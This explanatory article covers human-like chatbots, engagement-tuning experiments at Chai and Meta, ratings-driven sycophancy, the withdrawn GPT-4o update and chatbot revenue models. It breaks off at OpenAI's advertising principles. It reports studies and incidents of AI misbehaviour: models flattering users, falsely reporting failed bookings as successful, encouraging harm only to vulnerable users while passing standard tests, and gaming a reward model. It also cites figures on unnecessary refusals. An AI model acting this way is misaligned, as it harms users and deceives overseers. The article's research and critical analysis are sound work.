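# Human-like chatbots, engagement and harm to children and other users

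## What human-like chatbots are and what critics say about them

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Simple ones date from the 1960s. The chatbots that spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 converse well enough that some people use them as friends, romantic partners or counsellors, as well as for work and homework. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) cites a 2026 Pew survey showing that about half of American adults and 64% of American teenagers use chatbots. Critics say that companies deliberately make chatbots human-like, that this leads people to become attached to them, and that the companies profit from the attachment in ways that harm users, especially children.

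Nearly all of these products run on a large language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. Given the conversation so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. The model usually learns first from a very large body of text, and the company then adjusts it, partly with people's judgements of its replies (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). Before the user's first message, the company usually inserts hidden instructions that can give the model a name, a character and a manner. The same model can therefore work as a tax helper in one product and as a girlfriend in another.

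### Kinds of product

Companies sell some chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, as general-purpose assistants and offer others, called AI companions, as a friend, partner or character. Replika's website, for instance, introduces "The AI companion who cares", as Claypool (2026) notes in *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen. *The Rise of AI Companions*, an issue brief from the Toronto children's hospital SickKids, lists longer memory, emotional affirmation and intimate conversation as the features that separate companions from task-oriented chatbots.

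User-made characters are a type of companion chatbot. On Character.AI, anyone can write a short description of a real or invented person, and the site's model will play that character for anyone who opens the chat. Talking toys are dolls or stuffed animals with a microphone and speaker connected to a model, such as FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma. Canada has strict physical, chemical and electrical standards for toys, but SickKids finds that rules for the risks of AI-enabled toys are missing.

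There is no clear line between assistants and companions, because users decide what they talk about. Wei (2025) testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives that many people use general-purpose chatbots for advice, therapy, companionship and romance. It is unclear how many do. Wei cites a 2025 survey that ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, whereas *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites American surveys in which 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice.

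### What makes a chatbot seem human

The simplest human-like cue is a name. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) describes an experiment that independently varied a chatbot's name ("David" or "bot#156"), its picture (a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer) and its writing style (friendly small talk or the flat style of a manual). *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy on Human Prosocial* (2025) similarly used the names "Jamie" and "AI-Bot-002", and separately turned the chatbot's emojis and its expressions of sadness and self-blame on and off. A company can therefore remove one human-like feature from a chatbot and keep the others.

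A voice gives a chatbot tone, pauses and laughter. Statements of feeling, such as "I missed you", present it as having an inner life. With memory, it can ask on Thursday about an exam the user was dreading on Monday. Some products also send unprompted messages, so the chatbot starts the conversation, whereas people normally decide when to use a tool. Such behaviour is called relationship-seeking when it invites a personal bond.

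In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) turned the list into a test. They defined 14 behaviours in four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states, and relationship-building. A second language model then played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four assistants from 2024. In one sample reply, the assistant tells a user anxious about parties that it likes to step outside for a few minutes to regroup. All four assistants behaved similarly, and the most common behaviours were validating the user and using first-person pronouns. Most of the 14 behaviours tended to appear for the first time after the opening exchange, so a test with only one question and one answer would miss much of this. However, the opening questions invited such replies ("What was your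 favourite thing to do as a child?"), so the rates do not apply to everyday use.

### Why people respond

Human-likeness is a property of the product, while anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of human feelings, thoughts or intentions to something that is not human. It takes little to prompt anthropomorphism, as MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum showed by accident with ELIZA, the first chatbot.

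Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained in full how his chatbot works. The program scans a sentence for keywords, takes the one with the highest rank and tries that keyword's templates until one fits. For "It seems that you hate me", the template is (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words. It splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reply rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) then inserts the third part to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The program does this without any representation of what hating is. If it finds no keyword, it prints a filler such as "Please go on" or goes back to an earlier remark.

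Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a psychotherapist who mostly reflects the patient's statements back, because a therapist can plausibly appear to know nothing about the world. If a therapist answers a remark about a boat ride with "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes a purpose behind the question and so supplies the understanding that the program lacks. Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Others knew that it was a program. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him develop it over months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. These are anecdotes from one laboratory, but they illustrate a distinction that people often miss between believing that a machine is a person and treating it like one.

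In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues built a theory on that difference, which they called "computers are social actors". In their best-known experiment, published in 1994, a desktop computer tutored students, tested them and praised its own teaching. Students rated the tutor 5.6 on average when they answered on the same machine and 4.5 when they answered on an identical machine in another room. They were apparently being polite to the computer that had taught them. Nass and colleagues thought this reaction was automatic because human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially, so they expected it to persist even in people experienced with computers.

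The effect may no longer hold for desktop computers. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, where the original had about ten in each group, and both groups rated the tutor 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to machines only while the machines are new, but also raises the possibility that people today assume all computers share data and so were polite on both. The result may not extend to companion chatbots, which constantly call themselves "I" and show emotion, because the tutoring program did neither. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* expects the effect to still hold for chatbots, since they are recent and give stronger social cues. That is a reasonable guess, but if Heyselaar is right about novelty, the effect will fade as chatbots become familiar.

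*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) offers a different theory, about why some people anthropomorphise more than others. It names three factors. The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply, which is more likely when the thing has a name or a voice. The second is the wish to understand and predict the thing's behaviour. People assume it has intentions when they cannot see the mechanism, and few users can see how a language model works. The third is the desire for social contact, so people who lack company should anthropomorphise more.

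Evidence that loneliness makes people more likely to anthropomorphise predates modern chatbots. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* reviews studies in which people who felt disconnected saw pets as more thoughtful and sympathetic, and in which people reminded of their own social ties were less inclined to anthropomorphise. This complicates much of the research on chatbots, because if lonely people see more humanity in a chatbot and use it more, heavy users will be lonelier than light users even if the chatbot has no effect on loneliness.

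### Engagement, retention and dependence

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in time, messages or sessions. Claypool puts average daily use of Character.AI as high as 93 minutes, 18 minutes more than TikTok. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set number of days. If 1,000 people install an app on 1 March and 200 of them open it on 31 March, its thirty-day retention is 20%. Either figure can be high for a product that serves people well or for one they wish they could stop using.

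Someone is emotionally dependent on a chatbot if they feel they need it and are distressed without it. A programmer who keeps an assistant open for eight hours a day and forgets about it at the weekend is a heavy user, but not a dependent one. Someone who talks over bad days with a companion, sees friends too, and doesn't mind when the app is down relies on it in the ordinary way. Someone who cannot settle or sleep during an outage, and has stopped turning to anyone else, is dependent.

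Nguyen and colleagues similarly distinguish emotional reliance, which they do not regard as a problem in itself, from overreliance, which is compulsive, exclusive or reduces the user's autonomy. Sharma and colleagues grade dependency separately from attachment. On their scale, a user with mild dependency checks the assistant out of habit, one with moderate dependency feels distress when it is unavailable, and one with severe dependency cannot get through the day without it. Hours of use are a poor measure of dependency. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults' own sense of being dependent did not match time-based measures. Questionnaires come closer when they cover how users feel without the chatbot, as one scale does with the item "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots".

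### The critics' case

Claypool's report is among the fullest statements of the case against these products. It comes down to five claims:

1. Companies build the products to seem human.
2. Seeming human causes users to become attached.
3. Companies tune the products for engagement.
4. Revenue rewards them for doing so.
5. Users, and especially minors, come to harm.

As evidence that chatbots are presented as human-like, Claypool cites marketing such as Character.AI's former slogan, "AI that feels alive". Claypool argues that businesses in an "attention economy" gain from more users, longer sessions and more personal disclosures, and so have reason to exploit the properties that lead to overuse. The argument about harm is that loneliness pushes people to seek company, so a product that soothes the feeling may remove that push and worsen their isolation. SickKids is particularly concerned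 about young people because children challenge a chatbot's answers less than they would a person's, and adolescents are unusually sensitive to social reward while their self-control is still developing. The effects on teenagers may be mixed, however, since *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) links constant availability and personalisation to social exploration as well as dependence.

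The claims support one another, but each could be false while others are true. A human-like chatbot can fail to engage its users. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked with a chatbot for three weeks and found it less likeable and less intimate each time. Users can also become attached to a chatbot that wasn't designed to encourage attachment, as when they deliberately steer a general-purpose assistant into a relationship.

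A chatbot can also become harmful without an engagement target. Sharma and colleagues, who studied Anthropic's assistant Claude, found that users gave above-average approval to conversations in which the assistant risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. A company that trained a chatbot on such ratings in good faith could still make it sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Engagement may also reduce profit. A company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind every message, so its most profitable customers may be those who seldom write.

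Attachment and harm are also only loosely linked. Among 114 conversations that Replika and Character.AI users donated, Nguyen and colleagues found signs of overreliance in 63.2% and observable harm in 10.5%. Harm can also occur without attachment, for example if a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a first-time user in crisis. These distinctions matter for remedies, because a ban on chatbots that profess love would not prevent that dangerous answer, and sycophancy that comes from user ratings would continue under a ban on advertising.

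### Dennett's objection

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to human-like AI whether or not it hurts a particular user. In a 2023 article in *The Atlantic*, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* excerpts, Dennett called programs that can pass for people "counterfeit people" and wanted the law to forbid both making them and passing them along. Forging a banknote is an offence even if the shopkeeper who takes it manages to spend it, because forgery damages the trust on which all other notes depend. Dennett thought counterfeit people threatened trust between people in the same way, and with it democratic consent. Dennett's proposals included a compulsory watermark, like the pattern that protects most currencies from copying, and "horrific penalties" for anyone who disables it.

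One reply to Dennett is that users of Replika or ChatGPT know what they are talking to and choose it. A commenter on the writer Andy Masley's blog argues that a bot that acknowledges it is not human is not a counterfeit, even if it resembles a person in other ways. If Dennett's argument is read as an objection to deception, it is much weaker when applied to a clearly labelled product. Philosophers on Daily Nous noted that Dennett had long held that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as a believer helps to predict its behaviour, which seems to make it hard to call a sophisticated chatbot a fake. Others answered that a system can have beliefs without being a person, so a ban on masquerading as human is consistent with his theory.

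Labelling a chatbot as an AI does not, however, answer the critics' worry about attachment. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a computer program, yet she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* makes the general point that telling people they are talking to an AI leaves the social cues in place, though it may change how people interpret them. The argument that users choose these products is stronger for an informed adult than for a nine-year-old with a talking bear, and even the adult chooses without knowing what the company has tuned the product to do.

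### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of these disputes are about facts, and the evidence is incomplete. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, observes that much of the evidence on companion chatbots comes from short-term studies or from the companies' own disclosures. Each method also misses something. Conversation records, for example, don't show what happens after the user closes the window. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone may act on a chatbot's advice, regret it and never return to mention it.

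| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company experiments and documents | What a company measured, knew and decided. An A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen users, shows how a change affected engagement | Whether users were better or worse off, unless the company measured that too |
| Randomised trials, which assign people to conditions by chance | Whether a feature or an amount of use causes a change in, say, loneliness | Effects over years, rare disasters, and effects on groups outside the trial, often including children |
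| Product audits, in which researchers pose as users | What a product will say to a certain kind of user on a certain date | How often real users get such replies, and what the replies do to them |
| Surveys of teenagers | How many use chatbots, for what, and how they feel about it | Whether chatbot use causes a problem or follows from it |
| Usage records | What people and chatbots write to each other, including patterns too rare for a survey to catch | Causes, and life outside the chat |
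| Court cases | One person's history in detail, sometimes with internal company documents | How common such cases are, and whether an allegation is true before a court has tested it |

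## How companies build engagement into a chatbot: their own experiments and documents

Companies seldom publish how they tune their chatbots, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether they tune them for engagement. The most detailed early account comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with friends, mentors and fictional characters played by a language model. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, described the company's method and tested it on its customers. Their stated aim was to make chatbots engaging so that more users would come back.

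### The Chai experiments

Chai started from GPT-J 6B, a freely available language model from 2021 with six billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The team trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary conversations had made its replies bland.

The team then needed a way to tell engaging replies from dull ones. Paying people to judge tens of thousands of replies is slow and expensive, so the team judged them by what users did. A reply counted as good if the user kept writing after it, and as bad if the user pressed the button that asks for a different reply. Chai also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, but 84% of the ratings were four stars, and training on them lengthened conversations by less than 10%.

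The team used these labels to train a reward model, a second program that scores replies. It was a small language model, about a fiftieth the size of the chatbot. It estimated the probability that a possible next reply would earn the "good" label, given the recent conversation.

The team left the chatbot itself unchanged and used the reward model to filter its replies. For each user message, the chatbot generated four candidates, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest. Suppose a user writes "I should go to bed", and the candidates include "Good night!" and "Wait, there's something I never told you". If users have tended to write back after replies like the second, the reward model will score that one higher, without anyone at the company having to write an instruction to keep people from leaving.

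Choosing from 16 candidates instead of four made conversations about 14% longer, but the team stayed with four because each candidate takes computing time and users dislike waiting. When the team added an artificial delay of one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

To measure the effect, Irvine and colleagues ran A/B tests on live users. They compared conversation lengths over about twelve hours. For retention they followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days, with each group using a single version throughout. One such test compared three reward models, each trained on a different label, with the same chatbot without a reward model:

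| What the reward model predicted | Change in mean conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The paper's main result, a rise in retention of over 30%, comes from the combined label. This is a relative increase, so if 10 in every 100 users would have returned on day 30 without the reward model, about 13 would have returned with it. Chai did not publish the actual rates.

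The label that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. Each retention figure has an error margin of about 4.5 points, so the gap between 24.7% and 30.3% may be chance, but the gap between 12.1% and 30.3% probably isn't. A likely explanation is that users ask for a different reply when they are annoyed, so the absence of such requests tracks satisfaction better than conversation length does. At Chai, a version built only to prolong chats would have missed more than half of the available gain in retention, though critics often treat engagement as one quantity that a company can increase.

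In the same tests, ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times as large added only 5. This kind of tuning is therefore limited mainly by the supply of conversations to train on, and the companies with the most users have the most conversations.

### How a small nudge lengthens a conversation

A reward model of this kind makes only a small difference to any one reply, but the differences add up over a conversation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose every user sends a first message and, after each message, sends another with probability p. A user then sends a second message with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on. The mean number of messages is therefore 1 + p + p² + p³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.90, the mean is 10 messages. If p rises to 0.94, the mean is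 about 17.

No user would notice being four percentage points more likely to continue, but the chance of stopping has fallen from 10% to 6%, and conversation length depends on that chance.

Real users differ far more than this formula allows. On 25 October 2022, half of Chai's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. If everyone continued with probability 0.94, practically no conversation would reach 500 messages, so some users evidently almost always continue.

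Irvine and colleagues computed their averages only from conversations of up to 100 messages, because a few very long ones made the mean unstable. That is a reasonable statistical choice, but the published gains in conversation length therefore leave out the users critics worry about most. The team also didn't ask users whether they were better off.

### From Chai to Meta

The Chai paper is dated, since GPT-J is far weaker than any current chatbot. It is also unfinished in places, with an "X" where an error margin should be. It describes a planned next step, a "fly-wheel" in which each new batch of conversations would be used to retrain both the chatbot and the reward model.

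Meta has since built such a loop for the user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions, eight of which followed the public launch in July 2024. The stated goal is to improve engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the share of periods in which a user was active, averaged over all users. If the periods are days, someone who chats on three days out of seven scores 3/7. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all, though the paper does not specify whether this is measured in messages, minutes or something else.

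Meta built its main reward model from the choices of trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. The model gave each reply a score, and the predicted probability that an annotator would prefer reply A to reply B was 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Other models predicted what real users would do, such as whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes or react with a thumbs-up. Unlike Chai, Meta then trained the chatbot itself to produce high-scoring replies.

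Meta compared each new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test before adopting it. Seven of the eight versions after launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The paper therefore shows that at least one very large company still tunes companion chatbots for engagement.

The gains did not necessarily come from manipulation. Over the same period, the chatbots broke fewer of the instructions that defined their characters, and unnecessary refusals fell from over 20% of replies to under 5% in tests on user traffic. Users had good reason to like both changes. The share of replies with a positive tone also rose, from about 45% to 60%, which could mean more warmth or more flattery. Meta screened conversations and new versions for safety violations. But the measures of reply quality that Nie and colleagues list cover things like emojis, preachiness and refusals.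 None covers dependence or whether users felt better for the time they had spent.

Version 12 shows how such tuning can fail. On conversations from user traffic, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, a much higher win rate than usual. But with real users, engagement breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to produce replies that scored well without being engaging, some of them full of emojis. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. It caught this error because engagement dropped, and the new version would have passed the A/B test if the same error had raised engagement.

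### How ratings turn into flattery

Many companies also train chatbots on explicit ratings, usually from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This can lead chatbots to flatter users even if everyone involved wants honest answers.

Reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in user ratings into a large difference in a chatbot's behavior. In this stage of training, the company scores the model's replies and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80% of replies that praise their business plan and to 70% of replies that point out its main flaw. Users like both kinds of reply, but if the scores are based on these ratings, praise scores slightly higher in every round. After enough rounds, the model may praise almost every plan.

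User ratings are misleading partly because people give them before they know whether a plan will fail, when a reply that spares them bad news feels helpful. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so a reward model trained on those ratings favoured flattery. They also found that users tended to rate final answers but not clarifying questions, which favoured long answers over useful questions. Meta decided not to train its chatbots directly on these signals, although it still used them to help select training examples.

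Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how bad the results of training a model on user feedback could become. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, talk with users simulated by other language models. The simulated users rated the replies, and the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process.

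The researchers tried four kinds of conversation. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave high ratings to encouragement. In the second, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the failure. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth, they asked about politics. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use, reporting failed bookings as successful, leaving out the risks of harmful choices and agreeing with extreme political opinions.

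The harmful behaviour was to some extent built in, because the researchers' simulated users rewarded bad replies. In a more troubling experiment, they made only 2% of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or over-dependent on the therapist, while the others seemed independent. After training, the same model gave sensible advice to nearly everyone and harmful encouragement to the 2%. It still did so when the descriptions contained no hint of gullibility, because any recognisable difference between the groups was enough for it to treat them differently.

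A company could easily miss this. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, and it scored no differently from the original model. An A/B test that averages over all users would show only that satisfaction had gone up.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on the standard tests. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model replaced one form of dishonesty with another. It stopped lying about failed bookings but more often tried to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

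No real person took part, and Williams and colleagues concede that the set-up for advice on harmful choices was unrealistic. They argue that the danger remains if even a small fraction of real users reward harmful replies. That seems plausible, but nobody knows how large the fraction is, and commercial developers combine ratings with many other signals that might limit the behaviour.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

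OpenAI found out in April 2025 that those other signals can fail. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users immediately complained that the model praised them excessively. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

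In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to having "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. The GPT‑4o update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, newer data and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so they probably contributed but have not been shown to be the only cause.

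OpenAI's automated tests looked good and users in the A/B test liked the new model, but some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. The release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, which the model was supposed to avoid under OpenAI's published guidelines. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the test results, despite the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

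For their New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) spoke to four employees, who said the winning version, known internally as HH, had stood out in the A/B test partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. If the employees are right, OpenAI gave more weight to a measure of retention than to a specific warning about flattery when it released HH.

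This was a matter of priorities, and neither account suggests that OpenAI intended to make a chatbot that flattered users. Withdrawing the update did not remove all the flattery. OpenAI went back to the March version, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those included the March version. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating.

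### What internal documents show about intent

Internal documents are better evidence of a company's intent than its product's behaviour, but the best-known example concerns what Meta allowed its chatbots to say, not how it kept people using them. In August 2025 Reuters revealed a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* reports that the rules permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. They prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

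Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the passages were erroneous and contradicted company policy, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. The document included a caution that acceptable replies were not necessarily ideal. Several departments had approved the rules, however, which makes them hard to dismiss as one employee's mistake. The published passages do not mention engagement, so they do not show that it was the motive.

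More of Meta's records became public in January 2026, when New Mexico's attorney general filed internal emails and messages in a lawsuit against the company. Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) reports the state's filing, not a court ruling as its headline suggests. The state alleges that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drove the company to reject safety staff's recommendations and leave children exposed to sexual conversations with chatbots.

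The messages themselves are more mixed. In March 2024 one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls to turn the chatbots off, but that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Notes of a February meeting record that Zuckerberg wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" and an emphasis on choice and non-censorship. But according to another message from that month, he wanted to block sexually explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers. All of this is second-hand, since Zuckerberg wrote none of the cited messages. Stone accused the state of cherry-picking and said the documents show that Zuckerberg ordered limits for young users.

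The filing contains only a hint about engagement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that. He evidently expected such conversations to be popular, but that doesn't show that Meta chose them because they were popular. The meeting notes give freedom of choice as the reason. In the same month as the filing, Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it had built a new version.

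Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines for a project in which chatbots message users first. The guidelines came from Alignerr, a contractor that labels data for Meta. According to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, they said the feature would help "improve re-engagement and user retention" as well as provide value for users. The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention* notes that Meta placed strict limits on the feature. The guidelines are fairly clear evidence that Meta valued a relationship-seeking behaviour partly for its effect on retention.

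The evidence about OpenAI and xAI comes from insiders, not published documents. Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and wrote that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* cites two people who said Musk had championed a measure called "user active seconds" at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. It tracks the time people spend conversing with the chatbot. A target for conversation time is much closer to what critics describe than a target for daily users, which can reward a useful product that someone may open for only a minute.

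OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company watches whether users return because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful. OpenAI has separately pledged not to optimise for time spent. The Code Orange goal does not break that pledge, but it gives employees a reason to worry when a safer model is less popular.

There is better evidence that some companies knew which users were at risk. Claypool cites a Harvard case study reporting that Replika's own research found its heavy users tended to be struggling, for instance with bipolar disorder, trauma or the loss of a job. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, considered turning it into a mental health app and saw the danger that a user "on the edge" might come to harm. The company decided against the change. At OpenAI, whose technology Replika once used, staff were debating emotional dependence as early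 as 2020. Gretchen Krueger, who worked there on policy research, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users had been foreseen. Such knowledge weakens the defence that nobody could have predicted the problem, though it doesn't show that the companies intended harm.

Complaints filed in court call for more caution because plaintiffs select what supports their case. Eight US states filed separate complaints against OpenAI in October 2026, but these are not eight independent findings, because they shared lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

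### The argument that manipulation loses customers

Companies can plausibly reply that manipulation is bad business because people eventually leave products that treat them badly. OpenAI came close to this argument after the GPT-4o episode, when it promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. On this view, companies can fix flattery by measuring success over a longer period, which brings their interests in line with those of their users.

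Some of the evidence fits the view that pushing for engagement can backfire. Chai retained more users by avoiding replies they disliked than by prolonging conversations. Meta's over-tuned Version 12 reduced engagement depth. Users noticed the flattery in a GPT-4o update within days, and their complaints led OpenAI to withdraw it. A chatbot that pleads with users whenever they say goodbye might likewise keep them talking for a few more minutes but lose them as customers later.

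The argument is weaker than it looks, though, because none of these companies has published a test long enough to settle it. Meta's A/B tests lasted a week and Chai's retention test lasted a month. The flattering version of GPT-4o also did well in its A/B test, including on users returning daily if the four employees are right, but OpenAI withdrew it because of complaints. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5, some users objected that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. By late November, OpenAI was letting customers choose the chatbot's personality, including a "friendly" one.

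Long-term retention is also a poor test for the users at greatest risk. Someone who is emotionally dependent on a chatbot will keep coming back, so a company that looks only at retention will count them as satisfied. If a chatbot harms 2% of users, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the company could lose all of them and its retention figures would barely change.

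## Advertising and the other ways chatbots earn money

Chatbot companies earn money in several ways that create different incentives, though critics tend to speak of a single business model that rewards engagement. Every reply takes computing power, so a long conversation costs more to run than a short one, and only some ways of charging recover the difference. Whether a company gains from a user who cannot stop chatting therefore depends on how that user pays.

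### What each source of income rewards

A company that charges a flat subscription earns money by keeping customers from one month to the next. ChatGPT Go, a low-cost plan, costs $8 a month in the United States. If each reply cost OpenAI half a cent in computing (an invented figure), a subscriber who received 200 replies a month would cost the company $1, while one who received 2,000 would cost it $10, and OpenAI would lose money on that subscriber.

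Subscriptions can still reward a company for its users' dependence. Companies usually limit free use, and the people who reach the limit are the most likely to subscribe. On ChatGPT's free plan, users can turn off ads if they accept lower limits. When they reach those limits, they may see a banner offering an upgrade or the option to turn ads back on, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. A user who is distressed without the chatbot has a stronger reason to pay immediately than one who wants a recipe and can wait until the next day.

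In-app purchases are one-off payments for extras, such as a new outfit for a companion or a block of additional messages. The seller earns nothing from long conversations themselves. It gains most from the few users who care intensely about a character, and has a reason to offer them extras when they are most involved. Under metered fees, a developer who builds an app on another company's model typically pays for the amount of text the model processes, so the model's owner earns more from every extra message, even if the app loses money on it.

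Advertising is the income that critics worry about most, and its effect depends on what advertisers pay for. OpenAI lets them pay per thousand views or per click, and its guide for advertisers, also titled *Ads in ChatGPT*, suggests a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. To continue the invented example, suppose a click earns $4, users click one ad in 200, and one reply in ten carries an ad. Advertising then brings in 0.2 cents per reply, less than the half cent each reply costs. If the user is choosing a laptop and every second reply carries an ad, the income rises to one cent per reply, and a longer chat is profitable. A night's conversation about depression would earn nothing from ads, because OpenAI does not place them near conversations about mental health.

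Such a conversation may still earn money indirectly if the person comes back every evening and sometimes asks about laptops. Companies that sell this kind of advertising therefore benefit more reliably from users who return regularly than from long sessions.

| Source of income | What brings in money | What a longer conversation does to profit |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | The customer stays, or moves to a dearer plan | Lowers it, unless the extra use prevents a cancellation or prompts an upgrade |
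| In-app purchases | The user buys an extra | Lowers it, unless it leads to a purchase |
| Metered fees | The model processes more text | Raises it |
| Ads beside the chat | The user sees or clicks an ad | Raises it if the ads earn more than the replies cost |
| Ads elsewhere, chosen with the help of chats | The user reveals something that improves the choice of ads | Raises it while the user keeps revealing useful things |
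| Free use without ads | Nothing | Lowers it |

Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and its computing costs at an estimated $9 billion or more. On 31 August 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, as Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) note in *Monetizing Intelligence*. That is about a twentieth of the company's 2025 revenue but roughly ten times the rate reported in the first weeks of the ad test. The incentive will become stronger if that growth continues.

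### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its plans on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It said that ads would help to pay for free and cheap access, and set out five principles:

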